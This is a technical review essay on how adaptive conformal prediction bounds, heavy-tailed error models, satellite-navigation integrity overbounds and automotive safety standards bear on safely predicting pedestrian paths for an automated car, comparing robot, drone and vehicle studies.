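When a robot passes an obstacle, how much its clearance might shrink matters much more than how much it might grow. A circle around a predicted position allows for the same error in every direction. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds a single number that measures whether the robot's next move uses up its clearance too quickly. Control engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function.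 Two learned functions estimate a low and a high value for that number in the current situation. ACI then moves both ends of the interval outwards or inwards by the same amount. The interval can be lopsided because the two estimates can lie at different distances from the prediction.

The software retrains both functions while the robot moves, so this design combines runtime adaptation with online learning. The design by Wu and colleagues does too, because it corrects its prediction models during operation. An assessor therefore can't attribute the results of either study to the update rule alone.

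Zhou and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot and a drone, each passing one stationary obstacle, with α = 5% and 100 runs for each of three kinds of random disturbance. With a controller that ignored uncertainty, the wheeled robot never finished safely, and the drone finished safely in 40 to 45% of runs. With either a symmetric or an asymmetric adaptive bound, both machines finished safely in every run. The wheeled robot's smallest clearance in 100 runs was 1.3 to 1.6% of the obstacle's radius with the symmetric bound and 0.3 to 0.6% with the asymmetric one. For an obstacle with a radius of 1 m, those clearances are 13 to 16 mm and 3 to 6 mm.

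Zhou and colleagues count the smaller clearance as a gain in efficiency, which is reasonable if the simulation contains every source of error. On a real street, a 5 mm clearance would leave no room for an error that the simulation omits. The distribution of disturbances also never shifted in the "time-varying" condition. The simulator chose at random between a bell curve and a uniform distribution at every step, which is equivalent to drawing from one fixed mixture of the two.

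### A self-adaptive vehicle with a fixed bound

Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, predict a bound on how far a damaged vehicle will stray sideways from its planned path. The bound varies with the manoeuvre, the curvature of the road and the state of the steering, but the same inputs always give the same bound because they calibrate it beforehand and do not update it at runtime. "Self-adaptive" in the title refers to the vehicle, whose controller compensates for faults in the steering and drive. Its planning software rejects any manoeuvre whose bound is too wide for the lane.

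The data came from 33,300 simulated runs, covering every combination of 222 road segments, 15 manoeuvres and 10 vehicle conditions, nine of them faulty. The segments' geometry matches the inner-city ring road of Braunschweig in Germany. The target coverage was 90%. With one calibration for all roads, coverage was 90.8% overall, but 94.3% on straighter segments and 84.8% on more curved ones. Calibrating the two groups separately gave coverage of 90.5% and 90.8%, respectively.

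In one example, a vehicle with badly damaged steering had to change lanes around an obstacle, with about 0.75 m to spare on each side. In the gentlest lane change, the vehicle was predicted to stray at most 0.45 m, and it strayed 0.26 m. For the sharpest, the predicted limit was 0.87 m, so the software would reject that manoeuvre.

Correcting the difference between straight and curved roads required a developer who knew which groups to compare, but no feedback during operation. Reuter and colleagues object to online learning in safety-critical uses because a system has to experience an error before it can learn from it, which may be too late. Adaptive bounds share this weakness, as the 37 misses in the street market showed. However, a fixed bound would not change even if worn tyres made the vehicle stray further than it ever had in simulation, and Reuter and colleagues say their method cannot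 support claims about conditions outside its data.

### From a frisbee to a crowd

In an early demonstration of runtime adaptation in a motion planner, Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee. The drone used model predictive control, which means that it planned a short series of moves, carried out only the first and then planned again, 20 times a second. Each plan looked half a second ahead. ACI set a separate bound for each of the ten look-ahead steps, and the software ran ACI with several step sizes in parallel, giving more weight to those that had recently worked well.

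Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each target miss rate and compared the adaptive bound with one from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling past data, and one from a Kalman filter with normally distributed errors. At a target miss rate of 2.5%, the drone's closest distance to the frisbee with the adaptive bound was on average a fifth of that with the bootstrap and just over half of that with the Kalman filter. The drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of cases with the adaptive bound and in all cases with the other two.

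Those success rates cover only the cases in which the planner found a path. It found one in 83.8% of cases with the adaptive bound, 87.4% with the bootstrap and 97.1% with the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute the adaptive bound's failures to sudden jumps in its size when the step size is too large. A car needs its fallback when the planner finds no path, which would have happened in about one case in six with the adaptive bound. Their safety theorem assumes that a path always exists, and it covers only predictions one step ahead, which is a twentieth of a second for the drone.

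The frisbee example has no reported coverage. In another example, with a swinging double pendulum, between 0.9% and 2.4% of one-step predictions missed, against a target of 10%. A short run can therefore also fall far below its target miss rate, with bounds wider than the designer asked for.

In later work on the missing paths, Wu and colleagues rely on a recovery action such as braking. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the planner adjust the confidence level until a path exists. This keeps the robot moving, but in tight spaces it can mean accepting a higher chance of a miss. Small allowances also add up quickly along a path. If each of 20 positions has a 1% chance of violating the safety margin, the paper's theorem guarantees only that the chance of at least one violation is at most 20%.

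Other teams changed the bound's update rule or its shape. *CoCoNav* applies the proportional and integral parts of conformal PID control to the errors at each look-ahead. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the circle around each person with an ellipse, so that the bound can be longer in the direction where errors tend to be larger. Coverage fell short of the 90% target with both shapes, though the ellipses generally came closer. The software clips the bounds so that the robot can still navigate, which removes the guarantee. The team measured coverage only one and two steps ahead, because the robot's safety calculation uses no later predictions.

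*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) describes GenSafeNav, the system that produced the circular bounds in that comparison. GenSafeNav drove a small wheeled robot, connected to a laptop with a graphics processor, through sparse and dense crowds outdoors. The later robot, which used elliptical bounds, detected people, predicted their paths and updated the bounds on a laptop without a separate graphics processor. Computing power is therefore no obstacle for a small robot, but neither demonstration resembles a car predicting two seconds ahead at urban speeds.

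### What recorded traffic adds

Recordings contain the prediction errors that real road users cause, which a simulator can only imitate. Two studies used nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, to test bounds calibrated on one kind of traffic and applied to another. Neither study updated the bound during use, so they show which shifts an adaptive rule would face but not how well it would handle them.

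*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a simple predictor, which assumes constant speed and heading, on 49,787 trajectories. Changing city made little difference: 90% of prediction errors were below 23.9 m in one city and below 23.7 m in the other. When the bound was calibrated on vehicles that drove straight and tested on vehicles that turned, it needed a correction for the shift to reach 90.5% coverage. An operational design domain (ODD) that lists approved cities could therefore miss the more important change, from driving straight to turning. This may not hold for neural networks, because a network trained in Boston may have learned how people drive there, whereas a constant-speed predictor doesn't learn from local driving.

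Shifts can also make a bound too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates a bound using data from road users moving slower than 5 m/s. With a target of 90%, coverage was 89.7% for other slow road users and 99.8% for faster ones. An adaptive rule would have narrowed the bound for the faster road users until more predictions missed. The same paper reports about 91% coverage across five scenes that the network had not seen in training, but it used half of the test data in each scene for calibration, and a car entering an unfamiliar street has no such data yet.

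*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) uses a much larger dataset, nuPlan, which contains over 1,300 hours of driving. It compares coverage and the size of the bounds across lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. A developer could replay such recordings in their original order and let an adaptive rule update as it would on the road. This would test the timing of the updates, but the recorded pedestrians would not react if the new car braked earlier, because they were responding to the car that filmed them.

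### How the test conditions compare

The four studies with the most detailed results differ in almost every condition that matters for the example car.

| Study | Target miss rate | Coverage reported | What changed during the tests | Delay before the truth arrived | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | 2.5% and 5% | None for the frisbee | Frisbee's flight departed from the linear prediction | Up to 0.5 s | 1,000 runs per target |
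| Wu and colleagues | 1% to 50% | None | System's behaviour, every 5 to 50 steps | One step | 10,000 steps per run |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5% | None | Random disturbances, no lasting shift | Up to about 0.2 s | 100 runs per disturbance |
| Reuter and colleagues | 10% | 90.6% | Faults in steering and drive | No feedback used | 33,300 runs |

The longest delay is half a second, while the example car has to wait two seconds. Late scores worsened both the misses and the overshoot in the street market, so good results with short delays may not hold for longer ones.

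None of the four studies tested a vehicle or robot around anything that could react to it. One drone test used a moving frisbee, and the remaining tests had stationary obstacles or none. The crowd experiments did include reactions. GenSafeNav trained robots among simulated people who either avoided or ignored them, then tested each robot with the other kind. The outdoor runs added real pedestrians, whose reactions were not programmed, though people may treat a small robot very differently from a car.

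It is also hard to tell how much driving the tests represent, because none of the four studies reports hours or kilometres. At ten predictions a second, each of Wu and colleagues' 10,000-step runs would last about 17 minutes. The studies do not report the computing time per update either, although Reuter and colleagues chose a small neural network partly to keep it low.

### Rare, severe failures

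If a controller completes a hundred runs without a collision, its chance of a collision per run could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Experiments of this size can reveal controllers that fail often and design faults such as the drone's missing paths, but they are too small to support claims about events that should happen less than once in thousands of hours. Researchers can stage such events in simulation, as Reuter and colleagues did with broken steering. This shows how the vehicle behaves after the steering fails, but estimating how often it fails requires other data.

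Weighting misses by harm does not solve this, because the guarantee limits an average. With Wu and colleagues' settings at α = 10%, a violation of the highest severity counts as 101 ordinary misses. The guarantee would allow about one such violation every 1,000 steps, or one every 100 seconds for the example car.

A larger weight would make the limit stricter, but recovery from a violation would take impractically long. Suppose the developer sets α at 1% and wants at most one violation of the highest severity in 1,000 hours, or 36 million predictions. The weight β would have to be about 360,000. After one such violation, the working level would fall so far that it would need about 36 million hits to recover, and the car would keep its largest circle for the next 1,000 hours. Because the rule adjusts only after a violation has happened, it suits frequent, mild violations much better than a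 fatal one.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) tests conformal bounds around a person's predicted movements, for a robot arm that shares its workspace with people. The bounds missed in 0.016% of cases on recorded human motion. To convert this miss rate into a chance of dangerous failure, the team placed recorded people at random positions around a robot repeating a recorded task, 265 billion times, and assumed that somebody is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of every operating hour. The resulting chance was below one in a million per hour, a limit that bounds based on bell curves did not meet. The conformal bounds also had a median volume 7.6 times lower than bounds built from the walking and reaching speeds in ISO 13855, a machinery safety standard.

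The number of placements is enormous, but they all reuse the same recorded movements. The team also removed movements faster than the standard assumes, so the result does not cover people who lunge or fall unusually fast. The method would be harder to apply to an adaptive bound. Random placements treat each moment separately, which works if the bound depends only on the current input. The example car's radius also depends on earlier errors, so a developer would have to simulate whole drives from start to finish.

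## Which error distributions are assumed, and how can they be tested?

A developer can use recorded errors to set the size of a circle that misses the pedestrian in 1% of predictions. There are never enough records to do this for a circle that misses once in ten million predictions, so its size depends on an assumption about how quickly large errors become rare. A few hundred independent encounters can test a claim at the 1% level, but no realistic test drive can test one at the one-in-ten-million level. Certified satellite receivers do work at that level, but they rely on physical knowledge about their errors that nobody has about errors in predicting a pedestrian's movement.

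### What developers assume about errors

The most convenient assumption is that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, because the standard deviation then determines every miss rate. If the example car's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 m in each direction, a circle with a radius of 1.21 m misses 1% of the time and one with a radius of 2.10 m misses once in a million. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected severity of a collision from the uncertain position, heading and speed of another road user. The method accepts other distributions, but the published code uses Gaussian ones. It also treats the errors in position, heading and speed as independent. A pedestrian who turns into the road often changes speed at the same time, which would violate the independence assumption even if each error were Gaussian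 on its own.

Many real errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. A common model for them is Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. With 5 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 0.4 m, 3% of errors fall outside the 1.21 m circle instead of 1%. About 0.3% fall outside the 2.10 m circle, which is 3,000 times the Gaussian figure. The radius would have to be 11 m for only one error in a million to fall outside. The developer also has to estimate the degrees of freedom, and that estimate depends strongly on the few largest errors on record.

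Heavy tails can arise because the data mix several situations. Suppose 95% of pedestrians walk steadily, with a prediction error whose standard deviation is 0.3 m in each direction, and 5% turn, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The combined standard deviation is 0.37 m, so a Gaussian 99% circle has a radius of 1.12 m. It misses 0.1% of the steady walkers and 54% of those who turn. A circle computed from the mixture itself would have a radius of 1.79 m and miss 1% overall, but the miss rate would double if twice as many people turned. Separate circles with radii of 0.91 m and 3.03 m would miss 1% in each group, if the car could tell who was about to turn.

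In *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity*, Julien, Bryant and colleagues, most of whom work for the receiver maker u-blox, study satellite positioning in cars. They fit a Student t distribution to the errors, with parameters that depend on how well the car is receiving each signal. They warn that a single model for direct signals and signals reflected off buildings has very broad tails and describes neither kind well.

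Split conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability, so it works for any error distribution, but it cannot extrapolate beyond the calibration errors. For a target of one miss in ten million, it would need at least 9,999,999 calibration errors.

The long-run guarantee of quantile tracking assumes only that error scores never exceed a maximum B, which was 5 m in the earlier calculation. If the network predicts that a man will stand still and he runs off at 5 m/s, the error reaches 10 m after two seconds, and a tracker that confuses two pedestrians can produce a larger one. Raising B to 20 m increases the number of misses the guarantee permits above the target from 101 to 401. Data cannot confirm B, because a future error may exceed every recorded one, so the developer has to justify it from running speeds and sensor range.

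### The cost of a wrong tail

Aviation uses a bound of 5.33 standard deviations for vertical position on some landing approaches. The table shows how often errors in one dimension exceed this bound and smaller ones under two distributions with the same variance.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Gaussian | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.2% |
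| 5.33 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

The probability that an error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations is about 10⁻⁷ under the Gaussian distribution and about 10⁻³ under the Student t distribution. With ten predictions a second and a pedestrian always in view, the Gaussian implies one miss in about 280 hours and the Student t implies one every 100 seconds. But the two distributions give almost the same probability of exceeding two standard deviations, so a developer who checked only 95% bounds would need more than 10,000 independent errors to tell them apart.

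Satellite errors show the same pattern. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that for GNSS (GPS and similar systems), a Gaussian may fit most errors well but underestimate how often errors exceed two or three standard deviations. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) reports that most errors from one satellite in Galileo, the European system, were within 2 m over the period studied, but the largest was 26 m.

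### Tests of coverage and shape

A binomial test checks whether the number of misses is compatible with the target. With α = 1%, 10,000 independent predictions should produce 100 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the count is 130, the bound is almost certainly too small, since a correct bound would produce 130 or more misses only about 0.2% of the time.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence when there are few data. With 300 predictions, the test rejects the bound at the usual 5% significance level only if there are at least 7 misses. A bound that misses 2% of the time, twice the target, would pass about 60% of the time. For a safety claim, the developer should instead assume that the miss rate is too high and require the data to rule that out.

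The count also doesn't reflect when the misses happened, so a binomial test would pass the street-market cycle of 21 consecutive misses in every 2,100 predictions. In 1998 the econometrician Peter Christoffersen published a test that compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a hit. In the market, a miss follows 95% of misses and 0.05% of hits. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the record is under these two separate rates than under a single constant rate. If misses were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of tests, but one market cycle gives about 210.

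The test needs adjusting for predictions 2 seconds ahead, because two predictions made 0.1 seconds apart share 1.9 seconds of the pedestrian's future, so even a well-calibrated bound will produce clusters of misses. The usual remedy, testing every 20th prediction, removes the overlap. But it would also spread the 21 misses in the market over 20 separate series, nearly all with one miss per cycle, and the test would no longer detect the clustering. A developer should therefore also limit the longest run of misses.

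If the predictor outputs a distribution rather than only a circle, the developer can check the distribution's shape with a probability integral transform plot. For each prediction, the developer calculates the probability that the predictor had assigned to an error no larger than the one that occurred. If the distributions are right, a histogram of these values is flat between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the predictor underestimates its errors.

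Suppose a predictor assumes Gaussian errors but the true errors follow the Student t distribution in the table. Of 1,000 errors, about 750 would lie within one standard deviation instead of the expected 683, and the plot would show this clearly. The outermost 5% of the predicted distribution would contain about 53 errors instead of 50, a difference too small to notice. The plot therefore reveals a wrong shape through common errors, and it would look perfect if a predictor's errors were Gaussian apart from one extremely large error in 10,000.

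Extreme value theory deals with the tail directly. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* explains that, beyond a high enough threshold, tails come to resemble a generalized Pareto distribution. If an error exceeds the threshold u, the probability that it exceeds it by more than y is then

(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential decline, and for Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom ξ is 0.2. The magazine describes a fit to five years of GPS errors that combined a Gaussian centre with Pareto tails. It followed the data much more closely than a single Gaussian bound and gave smaller position bounds.

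A small uncertainty in ξ makes the probability of very large errors highly uncertain. Suppose 1% of the car's errors exceed 1.2 m, and s is 0.3 m. With 10,000 independent errors, the developer has about 100 beyond the threshold. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.1, so the developer can hardly distinguish a ξ of 0 from a ξ of 0.2. The probability of an error above 3 m is 0.0025% if ξ is 0 and 0.019% if ξ is 0.2, which is about 8 times as high. For errors above 6 m, the probability is about 7,000 times as high.

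### How many independent errors a claim needs

If a bound misses with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer who sees no misses in 300 independent trials can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Claiming a miss rate below one in ten million with the same confidence would require about 30 million independent trials without a miss.

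An hour of driving with a pedestrian always in view gives 36,000 predictions, so a miss-free hour seems to support a rate below 0.0083%. But consecutive predictions are not independent trials. If the correlation between successive misses is ρ and fades steadily with time, n predictions estimate the miss rate about as precisely as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a fading time of 5 seconds, ρ is 0.98 for predictions 0.1 seconds apart, and the 36,000 predictions are worth about 360. The miss-free hour then supports a rate below 0.83%, a hundred times weaker than it seemed. At this exchange rate, a claim of one in ten million would take about 83,000 hours with a pedestrian in view and no misses.

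Even 360 may overstate the number of independent trials. If the car followed 60 pedestrians for a minute each, and each person's errors stayed similar throughout, the hour would provide about 60 independent trials and support only a claim that the rate is below 5%. If all 60 were walking down one wet street, the developer would learn little about other streets. The developer has to decide what counts as an independent trial before calculating the rate.

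### A test in rain and at long range

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much this decision matters. They studied whether an uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition still works in another, using software that detects cars with LiDAR, a laser scanner. They treated far distance and rain as candidate triggering conditions, which the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 defines as circumstances that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

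Patel and Jung's detector consists of four separately trained networks. One uncertainty measure rises when the networks disagree about a car's position and size, and the other rises when they are less confident that a car is there. The software rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames (single LiDAR scans). Patel and Jung chose the threshold in one condition, such as near distance, and applied it unchanged in another. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target was applicable in the new condition if the whole interval lay below the limit, and not applicable if it lay entirely above. Otherwise the result was inconclusive. They used an interval for bounded values because a frame's share can be any number between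 0 and 1, whereas a binomial test requires each outcome to be a hit or a miss.

They ran 240 such tests on two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. When they counted the data in frames, 168 of the tests were conclusive. With wrong detections limited to 1%, a threshold moved from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector failed on all five random splits of the data. Thresholds moved between near and far distances failed on some splits. In rain, thresholds failed only at looser limits. With a 10% limit, one threshold gave about 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain.

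Frames from one recording show the same cars on the same street, so they are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one unit, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive, all with the limit at 10%. By the exact form of the rule of three, a 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings without a wrong detection to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The test requires more because it allows only half the error probability allowed when choosing the threshold. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daylight rain, and KITTI's has 45. The failures in rain are therefore a reason for concern but not statistical proof. The rainy recordings also differed from the others in location and traffic.

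In rain, the study found that a standard measure of how well the uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of wrong detections nearly doubled. Uncertainty that ranks detections well therefore does not guarantee that an error limit still holds. Where a transferred threshold did meet the 1% limit, it rejected at least 71% of the correct detections, which made the output nearly useless.

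The detector is a weak example in some respects. The nuScenes version found only 40% of the labelled cars after the four networks voted. The thresholds were also fixed, and an update rule could not easily have corrected them, because the car gets no later feedback on which detections were wrong. A path predictor usually gets such feedback, because the car can observe the pedestrian's actual position after 2 seconds.

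Testing each condition separately multiplies the data a developer needs. Four kinds of weather, three distance ranges and three kinds of road user make 36 combinations. A claim that the miss rate is below 1% requires 299 independent encounters without a miss for each combination, or 10,764 in total. If the safety argument depends on all 36 claims at once, and the total chance of error is to stay at 5%, each combination needs 655 encounters, or 23,580 in total. A developer can oversample rain to get enough encounters, but must then correct for this when calculating an overall miss rate.

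### How a receiver computes a bound in flight

An aircraft on approach cannot observe the error in its satellite position, but certified receivers calculate a bound on that error, called the protection level, throughout the flight. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) describes how this works with a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS). Ground stations at known positions measure the errors in the satellite signals, and the system broadcasts corrections and standard deviations for the errors that remain.

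For each satellite i, the receiver combines four standard deviations into one, σᵢ. They cover the satellite's corrected orbit and clock, the delay in the ionosphere, the delay in the lower atmosphere, and noise and reflections at the aircraft. The vertical position error is a weighted sum of the satellites' errors, and the weights Sᵢ depend on where the satellites are in the sky. The vertical protection level is

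K √(Σ Sᵢ²σᵢ²)

For approaches, K is 5.33 because the designers allowed the vertical error to exceed the protection level with probability 10⁻⁷ per independent sample, and a Gaussian error falls outside 5.33 standard deviations with that probability. They assumed that errors become independent after 360 seconds, so a 150-second approach counts as one sample. An hour of cruising counts as ten, and the requirement is stricter, so K is 6.18 for horizontal position in cruise. Counting only independent samples is the same correction that reduced the car's 36,000 predictions to 360.

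The receiver compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, and declares the service unavailable for that operation if the protection level is higher. The vertical alert limit is 50 m for one type of approach, 20 m for a more demanding one and 10 to 15 m for the strictest. If the vertical standard deviation is 3 m, the protection level is 16 m, so the aircraft may fly the approach with the 20 m limit but not one with a 15 m limit. Similarly, the car's planner brakes when the circle is too large to pass.

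Like an adaptive circle, the protection level changes from moment to moment, but it doesn't depend on the receiver's own past errors. The observed errors come from ground stations whose positions are known precisely. For the more demanding landing approaches, the system must warn aircraft of a problem within 6 seconds.

### Overbounds

The formula treats errors as Gaussian, although real satellite errors often have heavier tails. Engineers therefore use an overbound, a simple error distribution chosen so that it never understates the probability of large errors. Bruce DeCleene gave the first rigorous version in 2000. If F(x) is the probability that the true error is at most x, and F_ob(x) is the same probability under the overbound, then F_ob(x) must be at least F(x) below the median and at most F(x) above it. The overbound then assigns at least the true probability to errors beyond any given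 point on either side of the median.

The whole error distribution matters, not only whether the Gaussian is wide enough at the 10⁻⁷ point, because moderately large errors from several satellites can add up to a very large one. *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, by Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, describes a case in which every satellite passes the check at that point and the position error still breaks the limit. DeCleene proved that if his stronger condition holds for each satellite's error, it also holds for the position error, provided that the errors are independent and centred on zero, and that both the errors and their overbounds are symmetric with a single peak. The proof replaces one satellite's error at a time with its overbound. Each replacement moves probability outwards, and because the other errors are symmetric with a single peak, the distribution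 of the sum can only spread outwards too.

Reflected signals often violate the symmetry condition. Later methods use a pair of bounds, one for errors to the left and one for errors to the right. With Gaussians centred at −μ and +μ, the pair works for errors of any shape, provided the satellites are still independent. The protection level grows by the weighted sum of the shifts, Σ|Sᵢ|μᵢ. According to Trilles and colleagues, μ often has to be very large because each Gaussian must bound the entire distribution, including the side where its own tail should be thin. A method from 2018 first finds a symmetric, single-peaked distribution for each side, then fits a Gaussian that has to cover only the outer half, which makes the shift much smaller.

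A Gaussian cannot overbound a heavier-tailed distribution everywhere, because its tail eventually falls below the heavier one. Engineers therefore check the condition only down to some probability below the required one. For Student's t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, a Gaussian that overbounds them down to a probability of 10⁻⁷ needs a standard deviation 6.6 times the true one. If the example car's sideways errors had that distribution and a standard deviation of 0.4 m, its bound at 5.33 inflated standard deviations would be 14 m.

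Distributions that fit the errors better can make the bounds less conservative. Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak, for the centre and a Gaussian for the tails. On real asymmetric errors, this reduced the average vertical protection level by 47% compared with the two-step Gaussian method. *Principal Gaussian Overbound*, which builds its bound from a mixture of two Gaussians, reports a reduction of more than 78% on urban data. For satellites whose errors have light tails, *Jackknife ARAIM* recommends the Gaussian because it is simpler.

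Even a well-chosen bounding distribution needs data to support it in the tails. One approach leaves the shape of the far tail unspecified and only limits its total probability. Trilles and colleagues show that these tail probabilities add up across error sources. With ten sources and a required risk of 10⁻⁷, each tail probability must stay below 10⁻⁸, and by the rule of three, verifying this would take 300 million independent error samples per source. Trilles and colleagues say that engineers therefore rarely use the method and often assume that the overbound holds throughout the tail.

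Inside GNSS concludes that the conditions for these guarantees generally do not hold in the real world, or that nobody can show that they do. Errors from different satellites are almost never fully independent, since their signals pass through the same atmosphere and reflect off the same buildings. Roturier and colleagues report that in 2000, experts at ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, found no general overbounding method and made each system's designer responsible for showing that the broadcast standard deviations meet the risk limit.

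Errors that are correlated over time cause a further difficulty. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* notes that standard overbounds are valid only when the receiver calculates its position from measurements at a single instant. A Kalman filter combines measurements over time, and *Overbounding GNSS/INS Integration with Unknown Gauss-Markov Error Parameters* (2020) points out that these overbounds are then not guaranteed to hold if the errors are correlated. The tracker that follows the pedestrian would often be such a filter, so a developer could not overbound the error in each sensor reading and assume that the error in her estimated position was also overbounded.

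Aviation also interprets its risk limit more strictly than as a long-run miss rate. Under what GPS World calls "specific risk," the requirement must hold in the worst combination of circumstances that anyone could know or foresee. ICAO's *Revised SBAS safety assessment guidance related to anomalous ionospheric conditions* requires integrity anytime and anywhere in the service area. Months of calm weather could not compensate for excess risk during an ionospheric storm, whereas a quantile tracker allows a low miss rate on quiet streets to offset a cluster of misses in a market.

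### Monitors for faulty satellites

An overbound describes the errors of working satellites. A broken clock can produce errors that no reasonable overbound would cover, so satellite navigation handles faults separately. In an SBAS, the ground system flags a faulty satellite as "don't use". In other systems, the receiver checks whether the satellites' signals agree, which it can do because it usually receives signals from more satellites than it needs.

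The designer has to know how often faults occur to decide how reliably a monitor must detect them. For the ground system, Roturier and colleagues calculate the permitted chance of missing a failure by dividing the required risk by the probability of the failure. If a failure had a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach and the required risk were 10⁻⁷, the monitor could miss one failure in 1,000.

Advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (ARAIM) uses fault probabilities in the aircraft. *Determination of fault probabilities for ARAIM* distinguishes satellite faults, whose cause can affect only one satellite, from constellation faults, whose cause can affect several at once. The longer 2019 journal version estimates the GPS probabilities from ten years of data. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, the original receiver monitoring relied on fixed assertions about GPS performance and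 fault rates, whereas ARAIM lets a ground system update them. Like runtime adaptation, this changes a bound after approval, but the new values come from an organisation that monitors the satellites, not from the aircraft's own recent errors.

Alonso Alonso, in *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, counted two satellite faults in five years, one of which lasted ten minutes. With a different error threshold of 25.04 m, the count rose to four, and one of the additional faults lasted more than six hours. Both counts were within Galileo's committed rate. Faults can be counted this way because there are few satellites, each is individually identified, and engineers can later check where each one actually was at any moment.

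### What a pedestrian predictor lacks

Engineers can separately measure the errors that a satellite receiver's clock, the atmosphere and receiver noise introduce, and the satellite geometry determines how these combine into a position error. The error of a neural network that predicts a pedestrian's path has no comparable breakdown. It depends on what the pedestrian decides to do, how she reacts to the car and how the network responds to an unusual input. A developer can record the total error but cannot derive the tail of its distribution from separately tested parts.

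Developers can build monitors for the faults they can name, such as a dirty camera or a tracker that swaps two pedestrians, but nobody can list every scene in which the network will fail or state how often such scenes occur. Without a failure probability, developers cannot calculate how good a monitor must be, as satellite engineers do.

Even satellite positioning loses some of these advantages on the road. Julien and colleagues expect alert limits of 0.5 to 10 m for cars, and warnings within about a second. Their system discards signals that disagree with the others and reports no position when too many are unreliable, as if the car were in a tunnel. The team used 112,405 position fixes to check an error bound meant to miss once in 100,000. A correct bound should miss about once in that many fixes, and even zero misses would only support a rate below 2.7 in 100,000, if all the fixes were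 independent. The team gives the goal for automated driving as less than one dangerous position error in 10 million hours and acknowledges that this is hard to prove by testing.

A pedestrian predictor is also harder to do without. If a receiver declares its position unavailable, the crew can abandon the approach, but a car that stops relying on its predictor still has a person in front of it and must act within a second or two. It could fall back on a physical limit to how far the pedestrian can move. At a top speed of 5 m/s, she stays within 10 m of her current position for the next 2 seconds. This limit needs no error distribution, but a car that had to avoid everywhere she could reach would stop in almost any street.

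## What do automated-driving safety standards ask of such a predictor?

The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers failures caused by faults in hardware or software, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both for AI, while ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 cover the automated vehicle as a whole. ISO sells the full texts of its standards, so for many clauses only the title is public. ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest to the subject, but its free part contains no rule specifically for a bound that recalibrates itself. Developers have to work out how the general requirements apply to such a bound. All five documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

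### ISO 26262: faults in hardware and software

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. These malfunctions can come from random hardware faults, such as a flipped memory bit, or from systematic faults, such as a programming mistake. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could prevent the harm. The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest.

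The main hazard for the example car is that it keeps driving when a pedestrian is in its way. This hazard would probably receive ASIL D because the pedestrian could die, the car meets pedestrians on every trip through town, and no driver can brake. Software that helps prevent the hazard inherits this level, which determines how rigorously developers must specify, review and test the software. ISO 26262 does not set a maximum failure rate for software.

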